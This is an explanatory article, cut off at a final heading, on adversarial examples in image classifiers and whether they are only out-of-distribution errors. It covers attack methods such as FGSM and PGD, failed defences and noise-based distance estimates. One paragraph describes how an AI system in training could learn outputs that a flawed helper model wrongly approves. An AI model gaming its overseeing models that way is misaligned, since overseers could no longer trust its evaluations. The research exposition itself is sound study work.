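# Adversarial examples as an open problem in machine learning, and whether they are only out-of-distribution errors

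## What is an adversarial example, and what does "out of distribution" mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or chosen to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier gives the new version a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied this failure intensively since 2013 and still disagree about what kind of failure it is. Some hold the distribution-shift view, that models do badly on data unlike their training data and an attacker simply looks for the worst such data. Others hold the separate-problem view, that adversarial examples need their own explanation or their own defences, which work on ordinary unfamiliar data will not provide. Much of the dispute arises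 because people often mean different things by "out of distribution".

### The discovery and the linear explanation

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from images that a network classified correctly and used the network's gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the output, to search for a small change that would produce a wrong label. On handwritten digits, the attacked networks got every altered image wrong, but accuracy was still 51% under random noise far larger than the attacker's changes. Images made to fool one network also often fooled others. The idea that these inputs fall outside the normal run of data also dates to this paper, which suggested that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, so they almost never turn up in a test set, but lie close to nearly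 every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who coined the term, credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with concurrent work on gradient-based attacks, published earlier in 2013. In a 2018 lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow also explains that until about 2013 image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that another kind attracted little interest. Once classifiers matched people on several benchmarks, an error on a picture that looked unchanged was surprising and needed explaining.

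Researchers first guessed that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that the networks are too linear, and that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions.

In a made-up example, a linear classifier labels a grey photograph of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and no pixel at either extreme. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results; a positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and this photograph scores +2, which the usual logistic formula converts to an 88% probability of "cat". The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, less than three of the 255 brightness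 steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0005, but all 10,000 together lower it by 5, to −3, and the probability of "cat" drops to about 5%. If the attacker had instead chosen at random whether to darken or brighten each pixel, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 0.05.

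In general, if an image has n pixels, the weights have average size m, and each pixel can change by at most ε, the attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. Random changes of the same size shift it in proportion to only the square root of n. The attacker's advantage over random changes therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect in a real linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%. The change is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. For deep networks, they proposed the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear near the input and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises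 the model's loss (the number that training minimizes). With ε again at 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The explanation is correct for linear models but less certain for deep networks. A common type of deep network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and the strict version of the theory requires the original image and its altered copy to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. A score can still climb steadily across many pieces, so the result does not refute the basic arithmetic, but linearity alone no longer seems to be a full explanation.

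### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

Experiments usually limit how much an attacker may change an image by setting a perturbation budget, written ε, and a norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 186 robust models with standard ones, uses the customary budgets. These are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by half its range, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. But under that ℓ∞ budget the attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, and the ℓ2 norm of that change can reach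 about 1.7.

The standard attack within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL)).

Here L is the model's loss on the correct label, ∇ₓL is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, and α is a small step size. The attacker repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss, then uses the projection Π to bring the image back within the budget. For ℓ∞, the projection limits each pixel's change to at most ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, which they took as a sign that no other gradient-based method would do much better.

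Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the lesson. At each step of training, an algorithm attacks the current model and then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it classifies the attacked images correctly. As a formula, the aim is

minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is the attacker's change, y is the correct label and E is the average over the data. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum. Because the model changes after every adjustment, the attack has to start afresh each time.

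Researchers then report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under the strongest attack they have tried within the budget. The measured robust accuracy is an upper limit because a better attack may lower it, so the accepted test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The early adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their own strongest attacks.

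### Two definitions

Everything so far fits a narrow definition, in which an adversarial example is a correctly classified input plus a small change that fools the model. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with this definition. A broader one, from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also uses the broader definition, referring to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

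Goodfellow prefers the broad version, and gives as an example a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He didn't alter the image, but looked for a setting strange enough to fool the model. He regards the small-change experiments as a "toy game" whose main merit is that nobody has to label the altered images, since an image changed only slightly must still belong to its original class. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) go further. They argue that the important feature of an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it, and that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes invisible.

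How plausible the distribution-shift view looks depends on the definition. An apple in a mesh bag is unusual, and hardly anyone would object to calling it out of distribution. A test photograph with every pixel changed by at most 4/255 looks exactly like the training photographs, so calling it out of distribution is a substantial claim that needs defending. The broad definition also includes an ordinary test image that an attacker left unaltered and picked only because the model gets it wrong, which is hard to call out of distribution. Most of the experiments in the dispute use small changes, so the narrow definition matters most for the evidence.

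### What "out of distribution" can mean

Most machine learning assumes that training and test inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that all inputs are drawn from the same distribution, which specifies how likely each possible input is, and that each draw is independent of the others. Attackers can break both parts of this assumption by sending unusual inputs, which changes the distribution, and by sending one successful input repeatedly, which makes the draws dependent.

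Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs a model is trained on and the distribution of inputs it receives in use. In the simplest kind, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) expresses this as p_train(x) ≠ p_ood(x) with p(y|x) unchanged. A typical case is a classifier trained on clear photographs and used in fog.

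"Out of distribution" makes sense as a comparison between two distributions or two large collections of data, but it fits a single image poorly, as Kindermans and Staats (2022) remark in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution data, defines the term as a relation between one distribution and a reference distribution. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) discusses another definition, under which a set of images is out of distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. The answer then depends on both the model and the threshold. In one test, a change in brightness lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 13%, but the classifier still got more than 80% of the images right, so the set could count as in or out of distribution depending on the threshold. Farquhar and Gal, in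 *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings of the term and warn that progress on one can be mistaken for progress on all of them.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) shows why we can't reliably identify out-of-distribution images by estimating the probability density of the training data and flagging images where it is low. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and new data follow a much narrower bell curve with the same centre. The distributions are very different, but the new points lie near the peak of the training density, so they have a higher density on average than the training data themselves. The problem is worse in high dimensions. Nearly all samples from a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre,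 even though the density is greatest at the centre, where practically no samples fall.

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) uses a stricter test, counting an input as out of distribution only if the training distribution could never produce it. This test applies to single inputs, but taken literally it may rule out almost no images, because a little random camera noise gives every combination of pixel values some tiny chance of occurring. In practice, calling an image out of distribution means that the training distribution would almost never produce an image like it. Many researchers think of this geometrically. They assume that realistic images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values, called the data manifold, and ask whether a given image lies on it.

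### Three claims

"Adversarial examples are just out-of-distribution errors" can therefore mean any of the following.

- Claim A: attacked inputs, taken together, come from a different distribution than the training data.
- Claim B: each attacked input lies where real data never, or almost never, fall.
- Claim C: the cause and the cure are the same as for ordinary distribution shift.

Claim A is true almost by construction. In *A Research Agenda* (2019), Goodfellow describes the standard attack as drawing an image from the natural distribution p_data, then searching for the allowed change that most increases the loss. This procedure defines a new distribution, p_adv. A fixed model has a single average error rate on any one distribution. The classifier of 3s and 7s gets 1.6% of clean digits wrong and 99% of attacked ones, so the two sets must come from different distributions. But this argument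 proves very little, because it would apply equally to a set containing only the ordinary test images that a model got wrong. The distribution p_adv is also unusual in that it depends on the model under attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that when the attacker works from the defender's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to detect or learn from, since retraining the model changes the attacked inputs too.

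Claim B does not follow. Goodfellow's own counterexample is the test set attack, in which an attacker feeds ordinary test images to a classifier until it makes a mistake, then sends that same image every time. A CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate makes a mistake after about 50 tries, so its error rate over 10,000 inputs rises to 99.51%. Goodfellow presents this as a breach of independence, but the resulting batch also looks nothing like a fresh sample from p_data, even though every image in it is a real, unaltered photograph. The distribution can also shift without an attacker while each input remains ordinary. *Contextures* (2025) describes one form of this, subpopulation shift, in which the new data all fall within the range of the old, as when a hospital trains a model on patients of every age and then uses it only on the elderly. Small perturbations might still move images off the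 data manifold, but establishing that requires evidence about where the altered images lie, which a rise in the error rate does not show.

Claim C is the one that matters for building a defence, and neither of the other claims establishes it. Knowing that an input is unusual does not explain why the model fails on it. In the worked example above, the classifier hardly reacted to random changes but failed under chosen changes of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar difference in training. A network trained on digits with random noise of size ε still misclassified between 86% and 90% of attacked digits, about as many as a network with no such training, while adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Researchers have not settled on how to classify adversarial examples either. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) puts distribution shift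 under non-adversarial robustness and treats attacks as a separate cause of changed outputs, whereas *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) places adversarial examples at the extreme end of the failures it studies.

Even so, Claim C may be right. A model's error set is all the points it classifies wrongly. The only difference between an attack and a random disturbance may be that the attack searches for a point in this set and the disturbance reaches one by chance. If so, a model's errors under noise would indicate how close the nearest adversarial example lies, and shrinking the error set would help against both attacks and noise.

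## Why do many researchers count adversarial examples among the central open problems?

Even if attacks and random disturbances lead to the same set of errors, adversarial examples could still be a large unsolved problem, because nobody has solved ordinary distribution shift either. People on both sides of the dispute can therefore agree that the problem matters, though some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

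### Most defences have failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences newly accepted at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. All nine claimed white-box robustness, meaning robustness even to an attacker who knows the model's structure and parameters, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and a seventh partly. The two they did not break were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and a related method, which kept 15% against perturbations half as large.

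The seven broken defences all relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. PGD needs the gradient, so if a defence makes the gradient useless, PGD finds no adversarial examples and the model looks robust, even though other attacks can still find them.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, whose designers included Goodfellow. They wanted to break the linearity that he and his colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, so they replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slightly different brightness usually produces the same row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers wrote a special attack for the encoding, and their model still classified 50% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attack could change each pixel by up to about 8/255. Athalye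 and colleagues ran the model forwards as usual but computed the gradient as if each jump from zero to one were a smooth ramp. This approximate gradient was good enough to cut accuracy to 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack cut that to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone, because the model had trained against the designers' weaker attack.

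The designers' own results contained a sign that their white-box attack had got stuck. It left the model's accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different model, with no access to the defended one, reduced it to 67%. An attacker with full access can do anything that an attacker without it can do, so the white-box attack should have reduced accuracy at least as far. Other designers tested too little. One team, whose defence randomly switched off parts of the network, tried only a single gradient step. Another team, whose defence randomly resized and padded each image, dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging the gradient over many random draws, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

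Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs, including an attack that fails on some images even when the size of the change is unlimited. Researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it misses some cases, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still be weak.

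Designers began testing their defences more carefully. In 2017 almost none tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended model.

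Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it, and others had used attacks that optimised the wrong quantity. One defence gave each class its own adversarially trained detector, which had to approve the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to hold because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the incorrect classes, when an attacker only has to fool the detector for the class the classifier picked. A corrected attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. In another case, Tramèr and colleagues read the designers' code and found that their version of PGD omitted a basic step, taking the sign of the gradient. A new attack on that defence reduced CIFAR-10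 accuracy to 0% without ever triggering the detector.

The failure of all thirteen defences doesn't establish a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked them to illustrate different ideas. They also allow that some of the ideas might help if someone tested them properly. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, while no number of failed attacks can prove one. Still, these failures give good reason to distrust a designer's own tests, even when the designer knows about earlier failures. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published models, gave the same impression in late 2020. One defence from ICCV 2019 and another from ICLR 2020 each had less than 0.3% robust accuracy there, hardly better than the undefended model's 0%.

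Adversarial training has remained effective, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists serious drawbacks, including that it scales poorly with model size. Some other defences have mathematical guarantees. According to the same paper, the guarantees for randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, typically cover only changes smaller than the ones people fail to notice.

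### The simplest version is still unsolved

The standard experiments test about the easiest version of the problem, because the defender knows beforehand how large a change to expect and in which norm. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images attacked with changes of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in 100 classes, the best model reaches 75.13% on clean images and 44.78% on attacked ones. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the figures are 78.80% and 62.12%.

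All three models use *MeanSparse* (2024), a technique that makes a network's internal features sparser after training. Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. The best CIFAR-10 model scores 78.21% under a 50-step version of PGD, three points higher than under AutoAttack. Even AutoAttack may miss some adversarial examples, since Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. RobustBench deals with this by restricting the kinds of model it accepts.

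Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved, but progress has slowed. Under AutoAttack, the early model by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. The top model on RobustBench had reached 65.87% by late 2020, and the best score rose only about nine points over the next four years. Recent gains on ImageNet have been larger, due to bigger models and much more training data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reached 71.54% under AutoAttack.

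A score of 100% is probably not a sensible target, at least on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a small experiment in which people classified the 2,629 attacked images that a leading model had got wrong. Their accuracy was at least 21 points lower on these images than on the clean originals, so some of the attacks made the images harder for people too. Assuming people would have got all the other attacked images right, their average over the whole test set would be about 90%, roughly 15 points above the best model. This comparison is loose because the attacker designed the images to fool a particular model rather than people.

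Higher robust accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model categorizes images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four leading robust ImageNet models, which score between 42% and 62% under AutoAttack. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the models confidently put in different classes, and asked sixty people to choose between those two classes. Each model matched the participants' choices about half the time on the pictures built to split it from another model, whereas the majority choice of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

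The "half the time" figure exaggerates the gap between models and people, because on each picture one model of the pair must agree with the participant and the other must disagree, so the four scores have to average about 50%. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, which is a smaller but still clear gap.

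### Robustness costs clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* compares robust models with standard models of the same architecture, or of a closely related one if nobody has published a standard accuracy for that architecture. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | All matched models | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
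| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Very few robust models beat their standard counterparts, and none does so by more than 0.4 points. The standard figures come from other teams that used other training methods, so part of the difference might have nothing to do with robustness. However, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a comparison by a single team, which trained three sizes of the same architecture on ImageNet both with and without adversarial training. The standard versions reached between 80% and 83% clean accuracy, and the team estimated that adversarial training lowered this by about ten points.

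Current methods for making models robust to adversarial examples reduce their accuracy on ordinary inputs. It is harder to say whether every possible method must do so. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the loss is inherent, and they supported the argument with a toy example.

Suppose each example has a label, +1 or −1, which a classifier has to infer from one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is also +1 or −1, and it matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless on its own. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the randomness. The average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 around +0.03 or −0.03, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

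Now let an attacker move every feature by up to 0.06. The attacker can shift the average of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier that was right 99.9% of the time is now wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that ignores the weak features and looks only at the strong one gets 95% with or without an attack, since 0.06 is far too little to turn +1 into −1. More generally, if the strong feature matches the label with probability p, where p is at least one half, and a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy can be at most

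pδ / (1 − p).

When p is 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data cannot exceed 19% accuracy under attack, even with more data or better training.

An objection to this argument is that the attack arguably changes the true label. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution they have in ordinary examples of the other class. Someone who knew exactly how the data are generated would now choose the other label too, because the 10,000 weak features together outweigh the strong one. The classifier's answer is marked wrong only because the scoring keeps the old label. A photograph of a cat altered by 8/255, however, is usually still a photograph of a cat, which is why people do so much better than models on attacked images. The toy case therefore proves that robustness reduces accuracy when the budget is large enough to turn one class into another, but it doesn't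 show whether the same trade-off exists for photographs at the usual budgets.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that, in another simplified setting, adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. The data in this setting come from bell-shaped clusters, which always overlap to some extent, so the same objection may apply.

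### Nobody has an agreed explanation

If researchers understood the cause of adversarial examples, they could presumably design a defence around it, but their attempts so far have gone badly. Athalye and colleagues broke both thermometer encoding, which came from the linear explanation, and PixelDefend, which came from the idea that adversarial examples lie where real images are very improbable. PixelDefend uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to replace each input with a similar but more probable image before classification. Its designers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%.

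Neither failure refutes the idea behind the defence. Thermometer encoding disabled the gradient but did little to reduce linearity, and PixelDefend's generative model may have been poor at distinguishing realistic images from unrealistic ones. The success of adversarial training doesn't support any particular explanation either, because the method does not depend on a theory of the cause.

The lack of an explanation is a fairly weak reason by itself for calling the problem central. Deep learning has many unexplained phenomena, and most of them don't get thousands of papers. The reason is stronger when combined with the failed defences, because without an explanation designers have to guess what might work.

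### A guarantee that turned out to be false

Catherine Olsson (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, distinguishes two reasons for studying adversarial examples that people tend to confuse. They may be a threat that somebody faces today, or a research problem that nobody knows how to solve. Olsson considers most of the usual justifications "overly literal" and instead justifies the research by treating adversarial examples as a proof of concept. Small changes that fool a classifier are easy to find, so we know that classifiers make obvious mistakes. A system is therefore unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier never making one.

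Adversarial examples are more troubling than ordinary test errors because someone can produce them on demand, starting from almost any picture that an undefended model gets right. This makes it harder to hope that a model's mistakes are rare, confined to difficult pictures and likely to disappear with more data. The ordinary errors of a classifier with 98% accuracy are compatible with that hope, even if some of them look silly.

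Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both studies of broken defences, makes a similar case in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His example is an altered picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. He says this is "not a real threat", since nobody is going to try to make a classifier mistake cats for guacamole, but he thinks it points to something fundamental about how easily machine learning models can be made to fail where it matters.

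The argument is especially strong for people who work on the safety of advanced AI. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, observes that most plans for aligning a powerful system rely on other models to help train or check it. If the helper has adversarial examples, the main system may learn to produce outputs that the helper wrongly approves. This could happen without a human attacker, because training itself searches for whatever earns approval. The article also concedes that the field has made only modest progress despite plenty of attention. This is a reason to call the problem important, but also to doubt that more of the same work will solve it.

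### Do real attackers make small changes?

The main objection comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who reviewed the literature on defences in 2018 and found well over fifty papers in which the attacker must start from a randomly chosen image and can change it only by a limited amount. Many of the papers gave security as the reason for these rules, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible.

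The most popular example was a stop sign that an attacker alters subtly so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that such an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and fools every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues make similar points about other standard examples. To get past a face recognition gate with a guard beside it, an attacker needs a disguise that also fools the guard. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose any photograph of the number plate.

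The evidence on what attackers do mostly supports them. Spammers put their advertisements in images designed from scratch to get past filters, or misspell the words that filters look for. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the changes because they just want to see the fight. Malware writers encrypt their code. None of these attackers starts from a random example or tries to stay within a small distance of it. Carlini made the same point about malware in slides from 2021, writing that perturbations measured by such norms "don't matter" and urging researchers to work on real systems with realistic threat models.

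The norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any of the usual norms. A defence that works within its norm bound may also be useless just outside it. Gilmer and colleagues took the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best under the standard rules, and drew a line across each digit at a random angle. The digits stayed readable, but an attacker with no access to the model's parameters or training data needed a median of only six tries to cause an error.

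Finally, Gilmer and colleagues argue that many defences make a system less secure. Defences often increase a model's errors on unaltered images, and the test set attack, which uses only unaltered images, succeeds sooner against a model that makes more of these errors. They conclude that we should assume any loss of accuracy on unaltered images is a loss of security.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with that last step in a separate passage. He thinks the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. The right balance between clean and robust accuracy then depends on how often attacks occur, which can be roughly estimated for CIFAR-10 from the figures in *VanillaBench*. The best standard model has 99.5% clean accuracy, and we can assume that it gets nothing right under attack. The most robust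 model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It makes fewer errors overall once attackers supply more than about 7% of the inputs, provided that they stay within the perturbation budget. A photo app will probably never face that high a share of attacks. A spam filter faces a far higher share, but its attackers ignore the budget.

Gilmer and colleagues have a strong case against the security justification, and Olsson's distinction incorporates most of it. But a research problem can be worth solving even if no one is exploiting it. Gilmer and colleagues come close to saying this when they suggest presenting the work as a contribution to machine learning instead of to security. Researchers still disagree about whether the small-change problem is a good research problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped that a solution to this toy problem would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, according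 to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions were simply trained to score well on the toy problem and did not seem to carry over. If that is right, the work is valuable less for the robust models it produces than for what researchers learn while making them. Carlini takes the same position in his slides, where he says he does not care whether a new defence is robust, as long as it teaches us something new.

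## Do errors under random noise already predict adversarial examples?

Image classifiers make more mistakes on images with added random noise, an ordinary distribution shift that involves no attacker. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that these mistakes and adversarial examples come from the same underlying problem. In slides for a talk on the paper, Ford and colleagues present performance under noise as a case of out-of-distribution generalization. The paper makes the strongest mathematical argument for the distribution-shift view because it uses a model's error rate under noise to predict how far away the nearest adversarial example is.

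### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise changes each pixel value by an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose we make many noisy copies of one clean image, and the noise never changes the correct label. Let μ be the share of the copies that the model gets wrong, and let d be the Euclidean distance from the clean image to the nearest point in the error set.

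In a linear model, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat surface. A noisy copy lands in the error set only if the noise moves it far enough straight towards the boundary. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so the movement towards the boundary also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model gets the copy wrong when this movement exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve produces a number below t, then

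μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the distance d to the nearest error is about 0.23. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and noise of this strength moves it by about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy copy. If images had only three values, the typical copy would be about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula for d and affects only how far the noise moves the image. In high dimensions, almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary.

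We can check this with the made-up classifier of cats and dogs, which had 10,000 weights of +0.05 or −0.05 and gave a photograph a score of +2. The Euclidean length of its weights is 5, so the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away from the photograph. Noise causes errors 1% of the time when σ is about 0.17, and a typical noisy copy is then about 17 away from the photograph.

The formula also shows how rare errors under noise must be for a linear model to be robust. To withstand all perturbations up to the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the model can get at most about one in 3.5 million noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. On ImageNet, people can hardly see a change with an ℓ2 size of 5. Ford and colleagues calculate that for the nearest error to be farther away than that, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ even under very strong noise, at σ = 0.6.

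### How closely networks follow the formula

The boundary of a deep network isn't flat, so the formula has to be tested on real networks. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the value of σ at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used PGD to search for the nearest error up to a distance of 1. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks (one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images and one adversarially trained) and two ImageNet networks (one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images). For most test images, the distance they found was close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further away than the formula predicts.

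One CIFAR-10 image shows the connection clearly. The network got about 1.7% of the image's noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.05, which implies an error at a distance of about 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the noisy copies that the network got wrong. The network also got this average wrong, although the average was only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy. Averaging cancels most of the random movement and keeps the movement towards the boundary that the errors share. Random errors were therefore enough to construct a fairly small adversarial change without the gradient.

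The true distances to the nearest errors may be shorter than the measured ones and fit the formula less well, because PGD finds a nearby error but not necessarily the nearest one. For example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as miniature poodles at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of about 0.25, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.19. But an attack that could choose any class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, the network would misclassify about 38% of noisy copies. Either the network very often mistakes noisy copies of this panda for an indri, or the boundary bends sharply near the clean image.

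The formula also doesn't show which failure causes the other. The paper's title suggests that adversarial examples follow from noise errors, but we could equally say that the boundary is too close to the image, so noise sometimes pushes the image across it. Someone who thinks adversarial examples are a separate problem could accept every measurement and still ask why the boundary is so close. The measurements do show that, for most of these images, an explanation of the noise errors would also explain why adversarial examples are so near.

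MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, is a clear exception. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small changes but handles noise worse than an ordinary network. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. Under pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so a network can in effect round each pixel to the nearer extreme, which removes any small change. Strong Gaussian noise pushes some pixels past the halfway point, and rounding then makes the change larger. A network can therefore move its nearest errors further away without making fewer errors under noise, at least on images as simple as these.

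### Training on noise does not remove the errors

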